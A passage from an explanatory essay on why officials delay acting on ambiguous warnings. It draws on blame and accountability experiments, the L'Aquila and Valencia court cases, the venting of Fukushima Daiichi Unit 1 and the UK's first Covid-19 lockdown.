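In their first study, 111 students at Princeton rated how much they would blame the government for failing to stop an attack with a hijacked airliner, a truck bomb or a rocket launcher. At the end of an hour of unrelated questionnaires, they rated how likely terrorists were to try each one. They assigned more blame for the airliner attack than for the truck bomb (3.50 against 2.90 on a scale from 0 to 6), but thought the truck bomb more likely (4.70 against 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 10). The blame a student assigned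 was almost unrelated to how likely the student thought the attack was. Whether the attack killed 50 people or 300 made no difference to the ratings.

In the second study, McGraw and colleagues surveyed 293 members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession is weighing outcomes by their probability. Half rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 attacks, and the other half rated how likely each attack was. All of them then rated how high a priority each attack should have in the budget. Their priorities closely matched their blame ratings, with an average correlation of 0.63 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 none), but only loosely matched their likelihood ratings, at 0.23. The pattern was similar among analysts with a doctorate and at least ten years' experience, at 0.73 and 0.20.

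The analysts were filling in a questionnaire and had no reason to fear blame, so their answers don't prove that fear of blame distorts policy. The third study, of 115 adults from an online panel, suggests a simpler explanation. People gave high priority to the attacks they thought most severe or most upsetting, and assigned much blame for them. Once McGraw and colleagues allowed for severity, the link between blame and budget priority was too weak to distinguish from chance. In terms of the cost-loss rule, people responded to the loss (L) and left out its probability (p).

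The fourth study is the most discouraging for officials. Some of its 180 adult participants saw a ranking of how likely each attack was, described as coming from experts. People setting budget priorities moved the likelier attacks up in response, but people assigning blame did not take the ranking into account. Suppose the mayor's engineers put the chance of dam failure at 0.5 per cent, half her threshold, and she rightly does not wake the town. If the dam then fails, this study suggests that pointing to the estimate won't protect her from blame. The evidence is thin, because only about 18 people answered each version of the question and the effect on budgets was borderline. But it fits a large body of earlier work on outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out.

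All four studies covered only misses. Nobody rated how much they would blame a government that closed an airport for an attack that never came, which is the comparison that matters most to the mayor. Participants also gave up almost nothing to choose protection, since they only had to mark a budget priority as high. Under those conditions, the prospect of blame encourages people to guard against whatever would look worst on the news. A burst dam would look very bad, which is a reason to expect some mayors to evacuate too readily.

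### Being answerable and being slow

*Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) reports the experiment closest to an emergency decision. It asked people whether a drug with known benefits and side effects was acceptable for the American market, and some of them felt they would have to justify their answers. People were less willing to accept the risk when the drug was not yet on sale, and also when they felt accountable. Accountable people judging a new drug with moderate or high risk were especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more lives than it took.

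Like the new drug, the evacuation would change the status quo, and the mayor could name the two or three hospital patients who would die on the road. Tetlock and Boettger thought that two causes reinforced each other: people dislike losses more than they value gains, and they expect blame from whoever bears the loss. They hesitated to call the result a mistake, because a choice that looks irrational when counting lives can look reasonable to someone who thinks officials should not impose deaths on particular people.

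Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, see the same pattern at the US Food and Drug Administration. They argue that the agency gives far too much weight to harm from drugs it approves compared with harm from drugs it holds back, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. The relatives of someone killed by an approved drug know what killed him, but the relatives of a patient who died because a drug arrived two years late may never have heard of the drug.

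Accountability tends to make judgement slower, though not always worse. In a review of 266 experiments, Aleksovska (2019) found that the most frequent effect was longer decision time. The extra minutes are usually harmless in a laboratory and may improve the answer, but people below the dam spend them at risk of the wall giving way.

An earlier pair of experiments suggests that accountable people may also weaken a warning before they act on it. In *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), people made predictions from useful evidence, either alone or mixed with irrelevant information. The irrelevant information made accountable people's predictions less extreme than those of people who did not have to answer for them. Suppose the gauge reading alone would lead an engineer to say 5 per cent. If it reaches him in a thick file with the dam's paint records and visitor numbers, and he knows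 that an inquiry may question him, he may say 3. Both figures are above the town's threshold of 1 per cent, but the same proportional drop would take a warning of 1.5 per cent below it.

### L'Aquila: convicted for reassuring

Two court cases show what happened to officials after people died. In early 2009, a long series of small tremors shook L'Aquila, a mountain city in central Italy. Most such series die away, and seismologists cannot tell beforehand which few will end in a large earthquake, so the tremors were an ambiguous warning. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, claimed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas, a method seismologists do not accept. When an earthquake he had forecast for the nearby town of Sulmona did not happen, the authorities reported him for spreading alarm.

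On 31 March, the Major Risks Commission, a panel that advises Italy's civil protection agency, met in the city for about an hour. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the agency's deputy head, told a television reporter that the situation was favourable, because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people could relax over a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake struck at half past three in the morning and killed 309 people.

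In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. Many families in L'Aquila usually spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. The prosecutors argued that official reassurance had persuaded some of them to stay inside, where they died when buildings collapsed. Newspapers around the world reported instead that Italy was jailing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that result a year later.

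The prosecution is poor evidence about whether officials risk blame for waiting, because it concerned something they had said, and nobody stood trial for failing to evacuate the city. That agrees with the experiments on omission bias, in which people judged an active contribution to harm more harshly than silence. An Italian official who wanted to avoid prosecution would learn from the case not to tell people that they are safe, which is a good lesson, but perhaps also not to tell them anything. The physicist who headed the commission in 2012 resigned after the first verdict because he thought its members could no longer work calmly.

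Giuliani was in trouble within days of his false alarm, while the seven men who reassured the city waited three and a half years for a verdict. Six of them were cleared two years after that.

### Valencia: an alert at eleven minutes past eight

The floods around Valencia on 29 October 2024 come closer to a test, because officials there were blamed for acting too late. Spain's weather agency, AEMET, raised its heavy rain warning for part of the province to red, the highest level, shortly after 07.30. The regional government's emergency committee met at 17.00. Its alert reached mobile phones at 20.11, when water had already swept through several towns. The alert told people to avoid travelling but did not tell those in basements and on ground floors to go upstairs.

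About twelve and a half hours passed between the red warning and the alert. If the people responsible understood the danger only when the committee met, the recognition delay was about nine and a half hours and the decision delay about three. They may have understood it earlier, or some committee members may have understood it later. El Español's *La causa judicial de la dana* (2026) notes that the river authority and the regional government give conflicting accounts. Execution was quick by comparison, because a phone alert arrives within minutes and most people can climb a flight of stairs in a minute.

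Some mayors had reacted sooner. The mayors of Cullera and Benimodo, two towns in the province, told the investigating judge that they had cancelled school classes the day before because of warnings from a private forecasting service, according to Europa Press' *El alcalde de Cullera dice que cuando le llamó Mazón el 29O*. According to the same testimony, Cullera evacuated some areas on the day itself after following the river gauges and talking to the river authority. By five or six that evening the flow there was falling, and the mayor was sending the regional government videos to show that all was under control. Some of Cullera's evacuation may therefore have been unnecessary, or may have seemed so at six o'clock. Elsewhere, people were already in trouble, and the emergency number took 19,821 calls that day, most of them around five in the afternoon, according to Onda Cero's *Macrocausa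 de la DANA* (2026).

The cost of the alert does not easily explain the delay. Keeping people off the roads for an evening costs far less than evacuating a city, and in a flood that rises within an hour, an alert can save a large share of those at risk. Even a very low probability of flooding must therefore have been enough to justify sending it. Reluctance to decide may have played a part, but the evidence so far is at least as consistent with slow understanding of the situation and confusion about who was in charge.

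Carlos Mazón, the regional president, spent much of the afternoon at lunch in a restaurant and reached the emergency centre after the alert had gone out. Within a month he dropped Salomé Pradas, the minister responsible for emergencies, from his government. He stayed in office for a year despite repeated demonstrations against him, and announced his resignation on 3 November 2025.

Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, a judge in the town of Catarroja, took charge of the criminal case in January 2025. By late October 2026 she had heard 690 people and counted 233 deaths, according to Europa Press' *Proceso judicial de la dana* (2026). She is investigating two suspects, Pradas and her deputy Emilio Argüeso, for negligent homicide and injury. No trial has begun. She has extended the investigation to 30 April 2027, though it is unlikely to end then, according to El Español.

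Mazón is not a suspect. He still sits in the regional parliament, and only the regional high court can open a case against a sitting member. In February 2026 the judge asked it to do so, arguing that his "voluntary exclusion" from the emergency had a decisive effect on the deaths. In March the high court refused. Under Spanish law, a failure to act counts as causing a death only when the person had a legal duty to prevent it, and the court found that Mazón had no such duty in the emergency. The judges also found no proven causal link between his conduct and the deaths.

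They went further and doubted whether anyone had yet linked the late and badly worded alert to the deaths at all. El Español reports that the investigating judge now has to find evidence of that link for each victim. If a man drowned at seven in the evening, for example, she would need to show that an alert could reasonably have gone out before seven and that he would have received and obeyed it. She therefore has to establish e, the share of the loss that acting would have prevented, separately for each person. It may be impossible to prove that an alert at five would have saved any particular victim, even though it is easy to believe that it would have saved many lives across the province.

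The high court's reasoning also gives presidents an awkward incentive to stay out of emergencies. The officials who ran the emergency are under criminal investigation, and the president, who stayed out of it, is not. Nothing in the ruling suggests that he kept away to escape responsibility, but a future president who cared only about avoiding prison would see that taking command brings the legal duty with it. Hood's agency methods rest on the same idea, which has so far held in court, if not in politics.

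Since then the arguments have mostly been about who was responsible. In June 2026 the provincial court allowed Mazón to take part in the case, and his first submission denied any responsibility by omission. In September his lawyers asked the judge whether she still had any line of inquiry open on him (Europa Press, *La defensa de Mazón pide a la jueza de la dana*, 2026). That same week, the judge held that Mazón's defence incriminated Pradas, according to *DANA* (Diari La Veu del País Valencià, 2026). The headline of *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) describes the judge as cornering the regional government while Mazón's position stays on hold.

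This kind of defence may help in court but damage the decision-maker's public standing. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves ran experiments in which an executive either accepted responsibility for a crisis or deflected it, and citizens thought better of the one who accepted it. They add that an executive fares better still when there is no crisis.

### Why waiting can still look safer

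Officials have lost their posts and faced prison after disasters, so waiting is clearly not safe once the danger has struck. An official choosing at two in the morning doesn't know whether it will strike. The mayor with a personal threshold of one in three expected a miss to hurt her twice as much as a false alarm, and she assumed that she would bear all of that harm herself. To allow for shared and delayed blame, let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a miss if she were the only person to blame, and k the fraction of M that she expects to bear after other people have taken their share and the courts have taken their time. She then protects herself best by acting when

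p > F/(F + kM)

Suppose a miss would hurt her twenty times as much as a false alarm. If she expects to bear all of that harm, k = 1 and her threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If she expects to bear a quarter of it, k = 0.25 and her threshold is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Her threshold would match the town's 1 per cent only if kM were 99 times F. Nobody has measured these quantities, and an official who vividly imagines prison may put kM higher than that and evacuate on very weak warnings, which is the fear McGraw and colleagues had in mind.

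The two court cases suggest why k is often small. The regional president in Valencia resigned a year after the flood, and two years after it the courts had still not tried anyone. The L'Aquila case took so long to settle that many mayors would have left office by then. In both places, several people also shared the blame at first, and some of them were later relieved of it.

F, by contrast, comes almost at once. By the next evening, the shops have lost sales, the hospital has moved its patients, the dam has held, and everyone knows who signed the order. A mayor who follows the cost-loss rule correctly will go through this many times, and she may also worry that people will ignore her next warning.

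Studies of disasters miss most of the officials who wait, because in most cases no disaster follows. If a hundred mayors each ignore a warning with a 1 per cent chance of being real, on average one of them faces an inquiry. The other ninety-nine have saved their towns a day's trade and may come to believe they have good judgement. L'Aquila and Valencia show only what happened after two disasters. To know whether waiting is the safer choice for an official, researchers would also need to count the ignored warnings that no disaster followed, and nobody keeps a record of those.

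## The venting of Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 in March 2011

Soon after midnight on 12 March 2011, the head of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station told his staff to prepare to release radioactive steam from one of its reactors, Unit 1. The release did not begin until about 2:30 p.m., and the reactor building exploded an hour later. The evidence suggests that the delay was mostly due to a mistake about a cooling system and to valves that nobody could reach. By early morning, some people in Tokyo suspected the plant's staff of hesitating. They had some reason to, because the release was certain to do harm and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), would be held responsible.

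### What venting does and what it costs

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If nothing carries the heat away, the cooling water boils and pressure rises in the steel vessel that holds the fuel. Some of the steam then gets into the containment vessel, a larger sealed shell around the reactor, and raises the pressure there too. If the containment bursts, operators can't control how much radioactive material escapes, or when. They can prevent a burst by venting, or opening valves on a pipe that leads to the plant's chimney. Lower pressure also makes it easier to pump in water from outside, since the fire engines TEPCO used can pump only against about eight atmospheres.

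Venting by any route was certain to release radioactive material over the surrounding country while people were still leaving the nearby towns. The amount depended on the route. The plant's engineers meant to send the steam through a pool of water at the bottom of the containment, which traps more than 99 per cent of the iodine. A second route bypasses the pool and releases far more. The plant also had a filter system, but the engineers expected the pressure to wreck it.

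In the cost-loss rule, C is the harm from the vented steam and L is the harm from a burst containment. Waiting for residents to evacuate, unlike waiting for more evidence, reduces C, but the pressure that makes venting necessary keeps rising.

SPEEDI, a government computer system, predicts where the wind will carry radioactive material. It forecast that anything released between nine that night and five the next morning would drift out to sea, according to *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter in the final report of an investigation committee the Japanese government appointed in May 2011. Officials set the forecasts aside because the system showed only direction, not dose. Judging by wind direction alone, that night was a better time to vent than anyone in charge realised.

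### From the loss of power to the explosion

The times below are approximate and come from *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the committee's December 2011 interim report.

| Time | What happened | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 15:37 | The tsunami knocks out Unit 1's backup generators and batteries, after the earthquake has already cut the mains supply | Recognition delay begins |
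| 16:42 to 16:56 | A gauge briefly works and shows the reactor's water level falling | Recognition |
| 17:50 | Operators find high radiation near the reactor building | Recognition |
| 23:50 | Containment pressure reads 5.9 atmospheres, above the permitted maximum of 5.2 | Recognition delay ends |
| 12 March, 00:06 | Site superintendent Masao Yoshida orders his teams to speed up preparations for venting | Decision delay of 16 minutes ends |
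| By 01:30 | TEPCO's president approves, and head office goes on to seek the government's consent | Execution |
| 03:06 | TEPCO and the industry minister announce the venting | Execution |
| 06:50 | The minister formally orders TEPCO to vent | Execution |
| 09:02 | The plant concludes, wrongly, that nearby residents have all left | Execution |
| 09:04 | The first two operators set out for the valves | Execution |
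| 09:30 | Radiation turns the second pair back | Execution |
| 14:00 | Workers start a borrowed air compressor | Execution |
| 14:30 | Containment pressure begins to fall | Execution delay ends |
| 15:36 | The reactor building explodes | |

Counted this way, recognition took 8 hours 13 minutes, the decision 16 minutes and execution 14 hours 24 minutes. The decision time depends on which instruction counts as the order to vent. Yoshida told his teams to prepare at 00:06 but did not tell the control room to go ahead until 09:02. Accounts that attribute the delay to hesitation treat the go-ahead as the order, which makes the decision delay more than nine hours and the execution time about five and a half.

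### Eight hours of believing the cooling worked

After the tsunami, Unit 1 had one cooling system that did not need pumps, the isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor flows through it, gives up its heat to a tank of water, and returns to the reactor as water. Its valves shut automatically when their control circuits lose power, to guard against leaks. When the batteries failed at 15:37, the valves probably closed and the cooling stopped.

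The emergency centre on site believed until late that night that the condenser was working, and so did TEPCO's head office in Tokyo, which followed events over a video link. When the committee later asked TEPCO's people what the valves do when they lose power, all of them said they thought the valves would close, but nobody had applied this to Unit 1 at the time.

Evidence that the isolation condenser was not cooling the reactor came in all evening. The water level was falling before the gauge went off its scale, and at about 17:15 the plant's engineers estimated that the water would drop to the top of the fuel within an hour. At 17:50 radiation kept the operators from checking the condenser's tank. At 21:19 workers got the water gauge going again with vehicle batteries, and it showed the fuel still covered. Heat and pressure had probably made the gauge unreliable by then, but its reading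 made the other warnings look harmless.

Yoshida was also more worried about Unit 2, where he could not confirm that any cooling was running. He told the committee that information on the reactors kept arriving and left no time to assess the important items together. His staff's training had assumed that a computer display would show the state of each reactor, and the display had failed. The committee did not accept this as a full excuse, because several of the emergency centre's twelve teams were there to interpret such information, and head office staff, who were in no physical danger, were following the same reports.

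The control room operators were the first to doubt that the condenser was working, though the order to vent would come from others. From late afternoon they began looking up how to vent without power. At 18:18, when some indicator lamps came back on, they opened two of the condenser's valves. They saw little steam, and at 18:25 they closed one of the valves again. The emergency centre heard that the valves had been opened but not clearly that one had been closed, and it continued to assume that the condenser was cooling the reactor.

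TEPCO knew that the plant as a whole was in trouble. It reported a possible failure of emergency cooling to the regulator at about 16:45, and the government declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03. The declaration is a clearer example of decision delay than the venting. The industry minister, Banri Kaieda, asked the prime minister, Naoto Kan, for approval at 17:42. Kan asked about the state of the reactors and the wording of the law, the officials could not answer, and he left for a short meeting with other party leaders. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the last chapter of the Investigation Committee's final report, concludes that Kan should have declared the emergency first and asked for details afterwards. The national government's first evacuation order, for people within three kilometres, followed at 21:23. An earlier declaration might have brought the order forward, though nobody has shown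 that it would have.

At 17:12 Yoshida told his staff to consider pumping water into the reactors with fire engines, but nobody seriously prepared for it until about two in the morning. The emergency plan did not cover this, and none of the twelve teams regarded it as its job. The fire brigade handled fires and rescues, the operating team dealt with pipes inside the buildings, and the repair team handled repairs. Workers then lost more time searching in the dark for the inlet, which the tsunami had hidden behind a bent shutter frame. TEPCO's own employees could not operate the engines, so a contractor's crew had to do it in high radiation that their contract did not cover. They fed the first water in at about 04:00, and a steady flow began at 05:46. This was purely an execution delay, caused mostly by the way responsibilities were divided among the teams.

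### The order to prepare, and the consents

At 23:50 a repair team connected a small generator to the containment pressure gauge and read 5.9 atmospheres. Yoshida now understood that the condenser had failed, that steam was pouring out of the reactor and that the fuel was probably damaged. Sixteen minutes later he ordered preparations for venting. Staff at head office heard the exchange over the video link, and the committee found that none of them objected.

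TEPCO had no precedent for venting and expected the release to have serious consequences for people nearby, so its head office decided to ask for the government's consent as well as its own president's. Kan and Kaieda agreed, having already heard from the chairman of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission and others that venting was necessary to save the containment. Head office then asked the plant to open the valves "at any cost", but only after Kaieda and TEPCO had announced the venting at three o'clock.

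Before the venting announcement, Kaieda's officials had learned that Unit 2's cooling was running, so they expected TEPCO to vent Unit 1 first. Akio Komori, the TEPCO managing director beside them, had not heard this and thought Unit 2 would come first. Neither side had proof, so they agreed not to name the reactor. When reporters pressed Komori on which one it was, he became confused.

The approvals for venting took three hours, from 00:06 to 03:06, with the containment already over its permitted pressure. They did not delay the venting, because at 03:06 the plant was still hours from being able to vent. If the operators could have opened the valves with a button, as the manual described, the same approvals might have delayed venting by three hours.

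### Fourteen hours at the valves

The vent valves needed electric power or compressed air, and Unit 1 had neither. The manual listed which buttons to press, but not where the valves were or whether anyone could turn them by hand. Staff searched for drawings in an administration building that had been off limits since the earthquake. They also tried to reach a contractor who knew the valves, and got through around dawn.

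Meanwhile the building became more dangerous. At 02:24 the emergency centre calculated that a worker could stay inside for about 17 minutes, at the radiation level it expected, before reaching the emergency dose limit of 100 millisieverts. Around four o'clock someone opened the reactor building's doors to measure the radiation, saw white smoke and shut them again. Twenty-one aftershocks shook the plant between midnight and 04:30, when Yoshida warned the control rooms that he was stopping outdoor work for fear of another tsunami. By five o'clock radiation had risen in the control room itself, and the operators were crouching at the end farthest from Unit 1.

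The minister formally ordered the venting at 06:50, but this gave the plant's staff no means of doing it. Prime Minister Kan flew in at 07:11 and told Yoshida, the plant's manager, to hurry, and Yoshida promised to start at around nine. Yoshida met Kan alone because he had no other manager to spare. The Investigation Committee found that the visit apparently did not affect the venting, but it questioned whether Kan should have left his office during a national disaster.

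At 08:27, plant staff learned that some residents of Okuma, the neighboring town, had not yet left. The Fukushima prefectural government asked TEPCO to wait until they had left before venting, and TEPCO agreed. At 09:02, having misunderstood a telephone call with the town office, plant staff decided that the evacuation was complete, although some residents were still there.

Control room staff had formed three pairs, leaving out the younger operators because of the expected dose. The telephones inside no longer worked, so each pair had to come back before the next could go. The first pair found their valve on the second floor by torchlight and opened it a quarter of the way, as the procedure required, taking about 25 millisieverts in little more than ten minutes. The second pair headed for a valve in the basement but turned back when they realised they might exceed the 100-millisievert limit,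 and the shift supervisor did not send the third pair.

Operators then tried three times from the control room to open the basement valve with air left in the pipes. When radiation at the main gate rose at 10:40, the emergency centre thought the vent had worked. By 11:15 radiation had dropped back and the containment pressure was almost unchanged. Operators could still try a larger valve, but it needed more compressed air than the plant could supply. Staff asked contractors for a portable compressor and found one at about 12:30 in an office on the site, along with a part that a contractor's employee adapted to fit the pipe. They put the compressor outside the building because of the radiation at the entrance, and started it at about 14:00.

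At about 14:30 the pressure in the containment was 7.4 atmospheres, and it then fell to 5.7. Television pictures showed white smoke coming from the chimney at 14:50, and Yoshida concluded that the vent was working. At 15:36 gas, probably hydrogen, exploded in the reactor building and injured five workers.

### Whether anyone hesitated

The committee rejected the accusation that the operators or the emergency centre had put off venting, finding no evidence for it. It blamed the late start on the mistake about the condenser. The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2011) attributes the delay in pumping in water to the same mistake.

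This account calls for some caution because the Investigation Committee depended heavily on interviews with the people involved, 456 of them by mid-December 2011, and anyone who had hesitated had good reason not to say so. TEPCO also relied on the testimony of those involved when it investigated itself. In its final report, the committee complained that TEPCO had not resolved contradictions between its employees' statements and the physical evidence.

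Much of the evidence on whether reluctance delayed the venting does not depend on what anyone remembers feeling. Control room operators began looking up the venting procedure hours before Yoshida asked for it, which people who dreaded the decision would have had little reason to do. Two of them entered the dark, radioactive building within two minutes of the go-ahead. The only openly chosen postponement, to let Okuma's residents evacuate, lasted 25 minutes from the plant's call to the prefecture and ended two minutes after the time Yoshida had already set. It should have lasted longer, since the agreed condition, that residents had left, had not been met. TEPCO and the prefecture were willing to leave the containment above its pressure limit until people had gone, but this delayed the vent by minutes at most.

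Avoidable delay is harder to rule out between about three and nine in the morning. Nobody touched a valve in that time, and the record doesn't show how much sooner a determined team could have started. Radiation, aftershocks, missing drawings and fear of another wave can explain all six hours. They could also have hidden a reluctance to send people in, which would be a more honourable reason for delay than the one officials in Tokyo suspected.

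Officials in Tokyo suspected reluctance to vent partly because they could not see what was happening at the plant. Kan and his ministers worked first in a room off the basement crisis centre and later on the fifth floor of his office, and relied for much of their information on TEPCO executives with mobile phones. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* records that Kan and his ministers learned of the Unit 1 explosion from television. Nobody on the fifth floor knew that a video link was carrying the plant's discussions to TEPCO's head office. The ministers had never seen the valves, and knew little more than that plant staff had promised to vent and had not done so.

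The long delay in recognizing the problem probably also made the venting take longer to carry out. Between 18:30 and 20:50 on the first evening, operators were inside Unit 1's reactor building opening water valves by hand, and at 20:07 one of them read a pressure gauge there. Yoshida barred entry at 21:51. If the emergency centre had understood the condenser's condition at 18:00 and worked out in time which valve to open, it might have sent people to the basement valve while they could still reach it. Opening the valve early would have done little harm, because a metal disc sealed the vent pipe and no steam would have escaped until the disc burst at about 5.4 atmospheres. The committee drew a similar lesson from the water valves, which the operators had opened just in time.

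Nobody knows how much damage an earlier vent would have prevented. By 02:45 the pressure inside the reactor vessel had fallen from about 68 atmospheres to about 8, although nobody had opened a relief valve. The Investigation Committee took this to mean that the fuel had largely melted and the vessel had begun to leak. It could not say whether lowering the reactor's pressure and pumping in water earlier would have prevented the explosion. In the cost-loss rule, e fell throughout the night by an unknown amount. The Science Council of Japan (2017) still counted the venting of Units 1 to 3 among the key issues that could have decided whether the accident became severe.

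### The seawater that did not stop

The plant ran out of fresh water at 14:53 on 12 March, after pumping about 80 tonnes into Unit 1. Yoshida had decided at around noon to use seawater next. Salt corrodes a reactor, so using seawater meant giving up any hope of running Unit 1 again. The committee found that head office knew of the plan and nobody opposed it, although it is often assumed that TEPCO held back to save the reactor. The hoses were almost ready when the explosion destroyed them, and crews laid new ones through radioactive rubble at dusk. Seawater began to flow at 19:04.

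At 17:55 Kaieda ordered TEPCO to inject seawater. Shortly after 18:00 he told Prime Minister Kan, who asked whether seawater could restart the nuclear chain reaction. Accounts of the answer differ. According to the interim report, which the committee called tentative because it had not yet interviewed Kan, the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, Haruki Madarame, told him there was no need to worry much. According to the final report, Madarame did not deny the possibility, and Kan asked for further study. Kan was not satisfied in either account. Ichiro Takekuro, the senior TEPCO engineer in the room, knew that the explosion had damaged the hoses and said they had an hour or two to decide. The meeting adjourned until 19:30.

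Takekuro rang Yoshida during the break to get answers for the prime minister, and learned that seawater was already being injected. He asked Yoshida to stop because the prime minister's office was still discussing it. The government's crisis centre, in the basement of the same building, heard at about 19:15 that the injection had begun, but the news did not reach the fifth floor.

Yoshida thought that if he stopped the seawater injection, he might not be able to restart it. He consulted head office and a TEPCO vice-president, who told him that they could not continue without the prime minister's approval. He then called over the man in charge of the injection and told him, too quietly for the microphones to pick up, to ignore the order to stop that he was about to give. He gave the order loudly enough for the whole room to hear, and the pumps kept running. Kan approved the use of seawater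 soon after his meeting resumed, and at 20:20 Yoshida loudly ordered the injection to "resume". TEPCO told the government that the earlier injection had been a test.

The advice to wait was poor, because the reactor had already gone more than four hours without water and the experts present thought a chain reaction unlikely. The Investigation Committee criticised the specialists for not telling Kan at once that stopping the water injection was clearly the greater risk. It criticised TEPCO's managers more strongly for asking for a stop merely because the prime minister had raised a question. Kan had asked for a study and had never ordered a halt. People who did not want to be responsible for ignoring his question passed it on as an instruction, which is close to the blame avoidance that Hood describes.

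Unlike in the usual case, the costly step was also already under way, so delaying it required someone to act, while Yoshida could continue it by doing nothing. This was not apparent from the official times. Anyone relying on them would have found a 76-minute gap between 19:04 and 20:20 and attributed it to political interference. There was an attempt to interfere, but the work continued throughout that period.

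Yoshida was right about the seawater, but it is unsafe for a plant superintendent to have to deceive his own head office. The committee found that advice from the prime minister's office usually matched what Yoshida had already decided, and so changed little. On the few occasions when the two conflicted, the plant and head office generally gave way, and the committee counted decisions at Units 2 and 3 among these cases.

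Japanese law allowed the prime minister to delegate some of his emergency powers to a local headquarters near the accident. This step was rehearsed in annual drills, but it still needed his approval during an actual emergency. On 11 March, officials from the regulator took the draft notice of delegation into Kan's office along with the emergency declaration, but missed their chance to ask him to approve it. They did not go back, despite repeated requests from the local headquarters. According to the Investigation Committee, the local headquarters eventually acted as though it had the powers.

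### Rules since the accident

The Investigation Committee recommended that the operator make decisions such as which water to use, because it knows the plant best, and that the government check those decisions and issue orders only when the operator's response is wrong or inadequate. In 2012 Japan replaced its regulator with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The amended emergency law bars the prime minister from overriding the authority's technical judgements on reactor safety. That would stop an order from the prime minister, but the seawater episode began with a question, which an anxious executive could still treat as an order.

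The authority's rules, in force since 2013, also require reactors of Unit 1's type to have a filtered steam vent with hand-operated valves. Both changes address problems at Unit 1. A filter reduces the harm from venting, so it lowers the action threshold and weakens the case for waiting until a town is empty. Hand-operated valves shorten the time needed to carry out the decision. Neither change would have helped Yoshida learn that the condenser had stopped, and because of the mistake about the condenser, his staff lost the hours when they could still have worked inside the building.

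Ten years after the accident, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident reviewed what Japan had learned. It called the events of 2011 a "management crisis" rather than crisis management, and saw the same faults in the government's handling of Covid-19, including the lack of an effective command structure in the prime minister's office and a bureaucracy that could not switch quickly to emergency work. It also listed an aversion to risks known only as probabilities.

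In *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama judged that the company's reform was only midway. He drew on the criminal investigation and trials, which showed that its management had put off protecting the plant against tsunamis. He urged managers not to set aside their engineers' technical judgement without good reason when lives are at stake. If TEPCO did hesitate over Fukushima, the clearest evidence is from before the earthquake, when the cost of protection was certain but the tsunami was only an estimate.

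## The first Covid-19 lockdown in the United Kingdom, March 2020

On 23 March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told the country to stay at home. The government's scientists had first met about the new coronavirus two months earlier. Much of the delay at Fukushima came from valves that nobody could reach, but a lockdown needs little more than a broadcast and a set of regulations. Ministers could have ordered one on any day, so nearly all the lost time was spent understanding the danger or deciding what to do about it.

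The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, examined those two months in its second investigation, Module 2, and published its findings in November 2025. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett described the response of the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as "too little, too late". She concluded that by 23 March the four governments had to impose a lockdown, but only because they had failed to act earlier.

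### From the first meeting to the order

China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about a cluster of pneumonia cases in the city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019. On 22 January Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, called a precautionary meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Vallance chaired SAGE throughout the pandemic, with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, as co-chair (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). On 24 January the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired a meeting of ministers in COBR, the government's emergency committee. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, and the UK confirmed its first two cases the next day.

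The advisers soon learned that the virus was making far more people seriously ill in China than the official figures showed, and that it had spread abroad. Hallett dates the warning signs from then, but they were still ambiguous. Health workers had stopped SARS, a related virus, in 2003 by isolating the sick, and the 2009 swine flu had killed far fewer people than planners feared. Nobody yet knew how often the new virus killed or how many people carried it without symptoms.

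All four UK governments knew their "reasonable worst case", a planning figure for the worst outcome that experts consider plausible. In that scenario, up to 80 per cent of the population, or more than 50 million people, would catch the virus. If one in a hundred of them died, there would be over half a million deaths.

Hallett calls February "a lost month". It became clear that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts could not cope with a pandemic, but the governments did not do enough about it. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, meetings in Northern Ireland and Scotland covered the virus only under "any other business" until 24 and 25 February. Johnson first chaired a COBR meeting on the virus on 2 March. The next day the four governments published a plan to contain the virus by finding infected people and tracing their contacts,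 and to delay its spread if that failed.

On 10 March Neil Ferguson, who led the epidemic modelling at Imperial College London, emailed a paper on when to start restrictions to Ben Warner, an adviser in the prime minister's office. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) heard that he was extremely keen for Johnson to see and understand it. By 12 March the UK had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths, though Vallance said that day that 5,000 to 10,000 people were probably infected. The government gave up on containment, asked people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for a week, and stopped testing most people outside hospital, which left it with even less information about the epidemic.

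SAGE concluded on 13 March that the country had more cases than it had thought, because data reached its modellers five to seven days late. Over the weekend of 14 and 15 March, the senior advisers changed their position. On 16 March Johnson asked people to work from home if they could, avoid pubs and stop all non-essential contact, and asked whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. These requests had no legal force. Ministers announced on 18 March that schools would close, and on 20 March they ordered pubs and restaurants to shut. The stay-at-home order followed on 23 March and gained legal force in England on 26 March. Daily deaths kept rising until about 8 April, because many people infected before the order were still falling ill.

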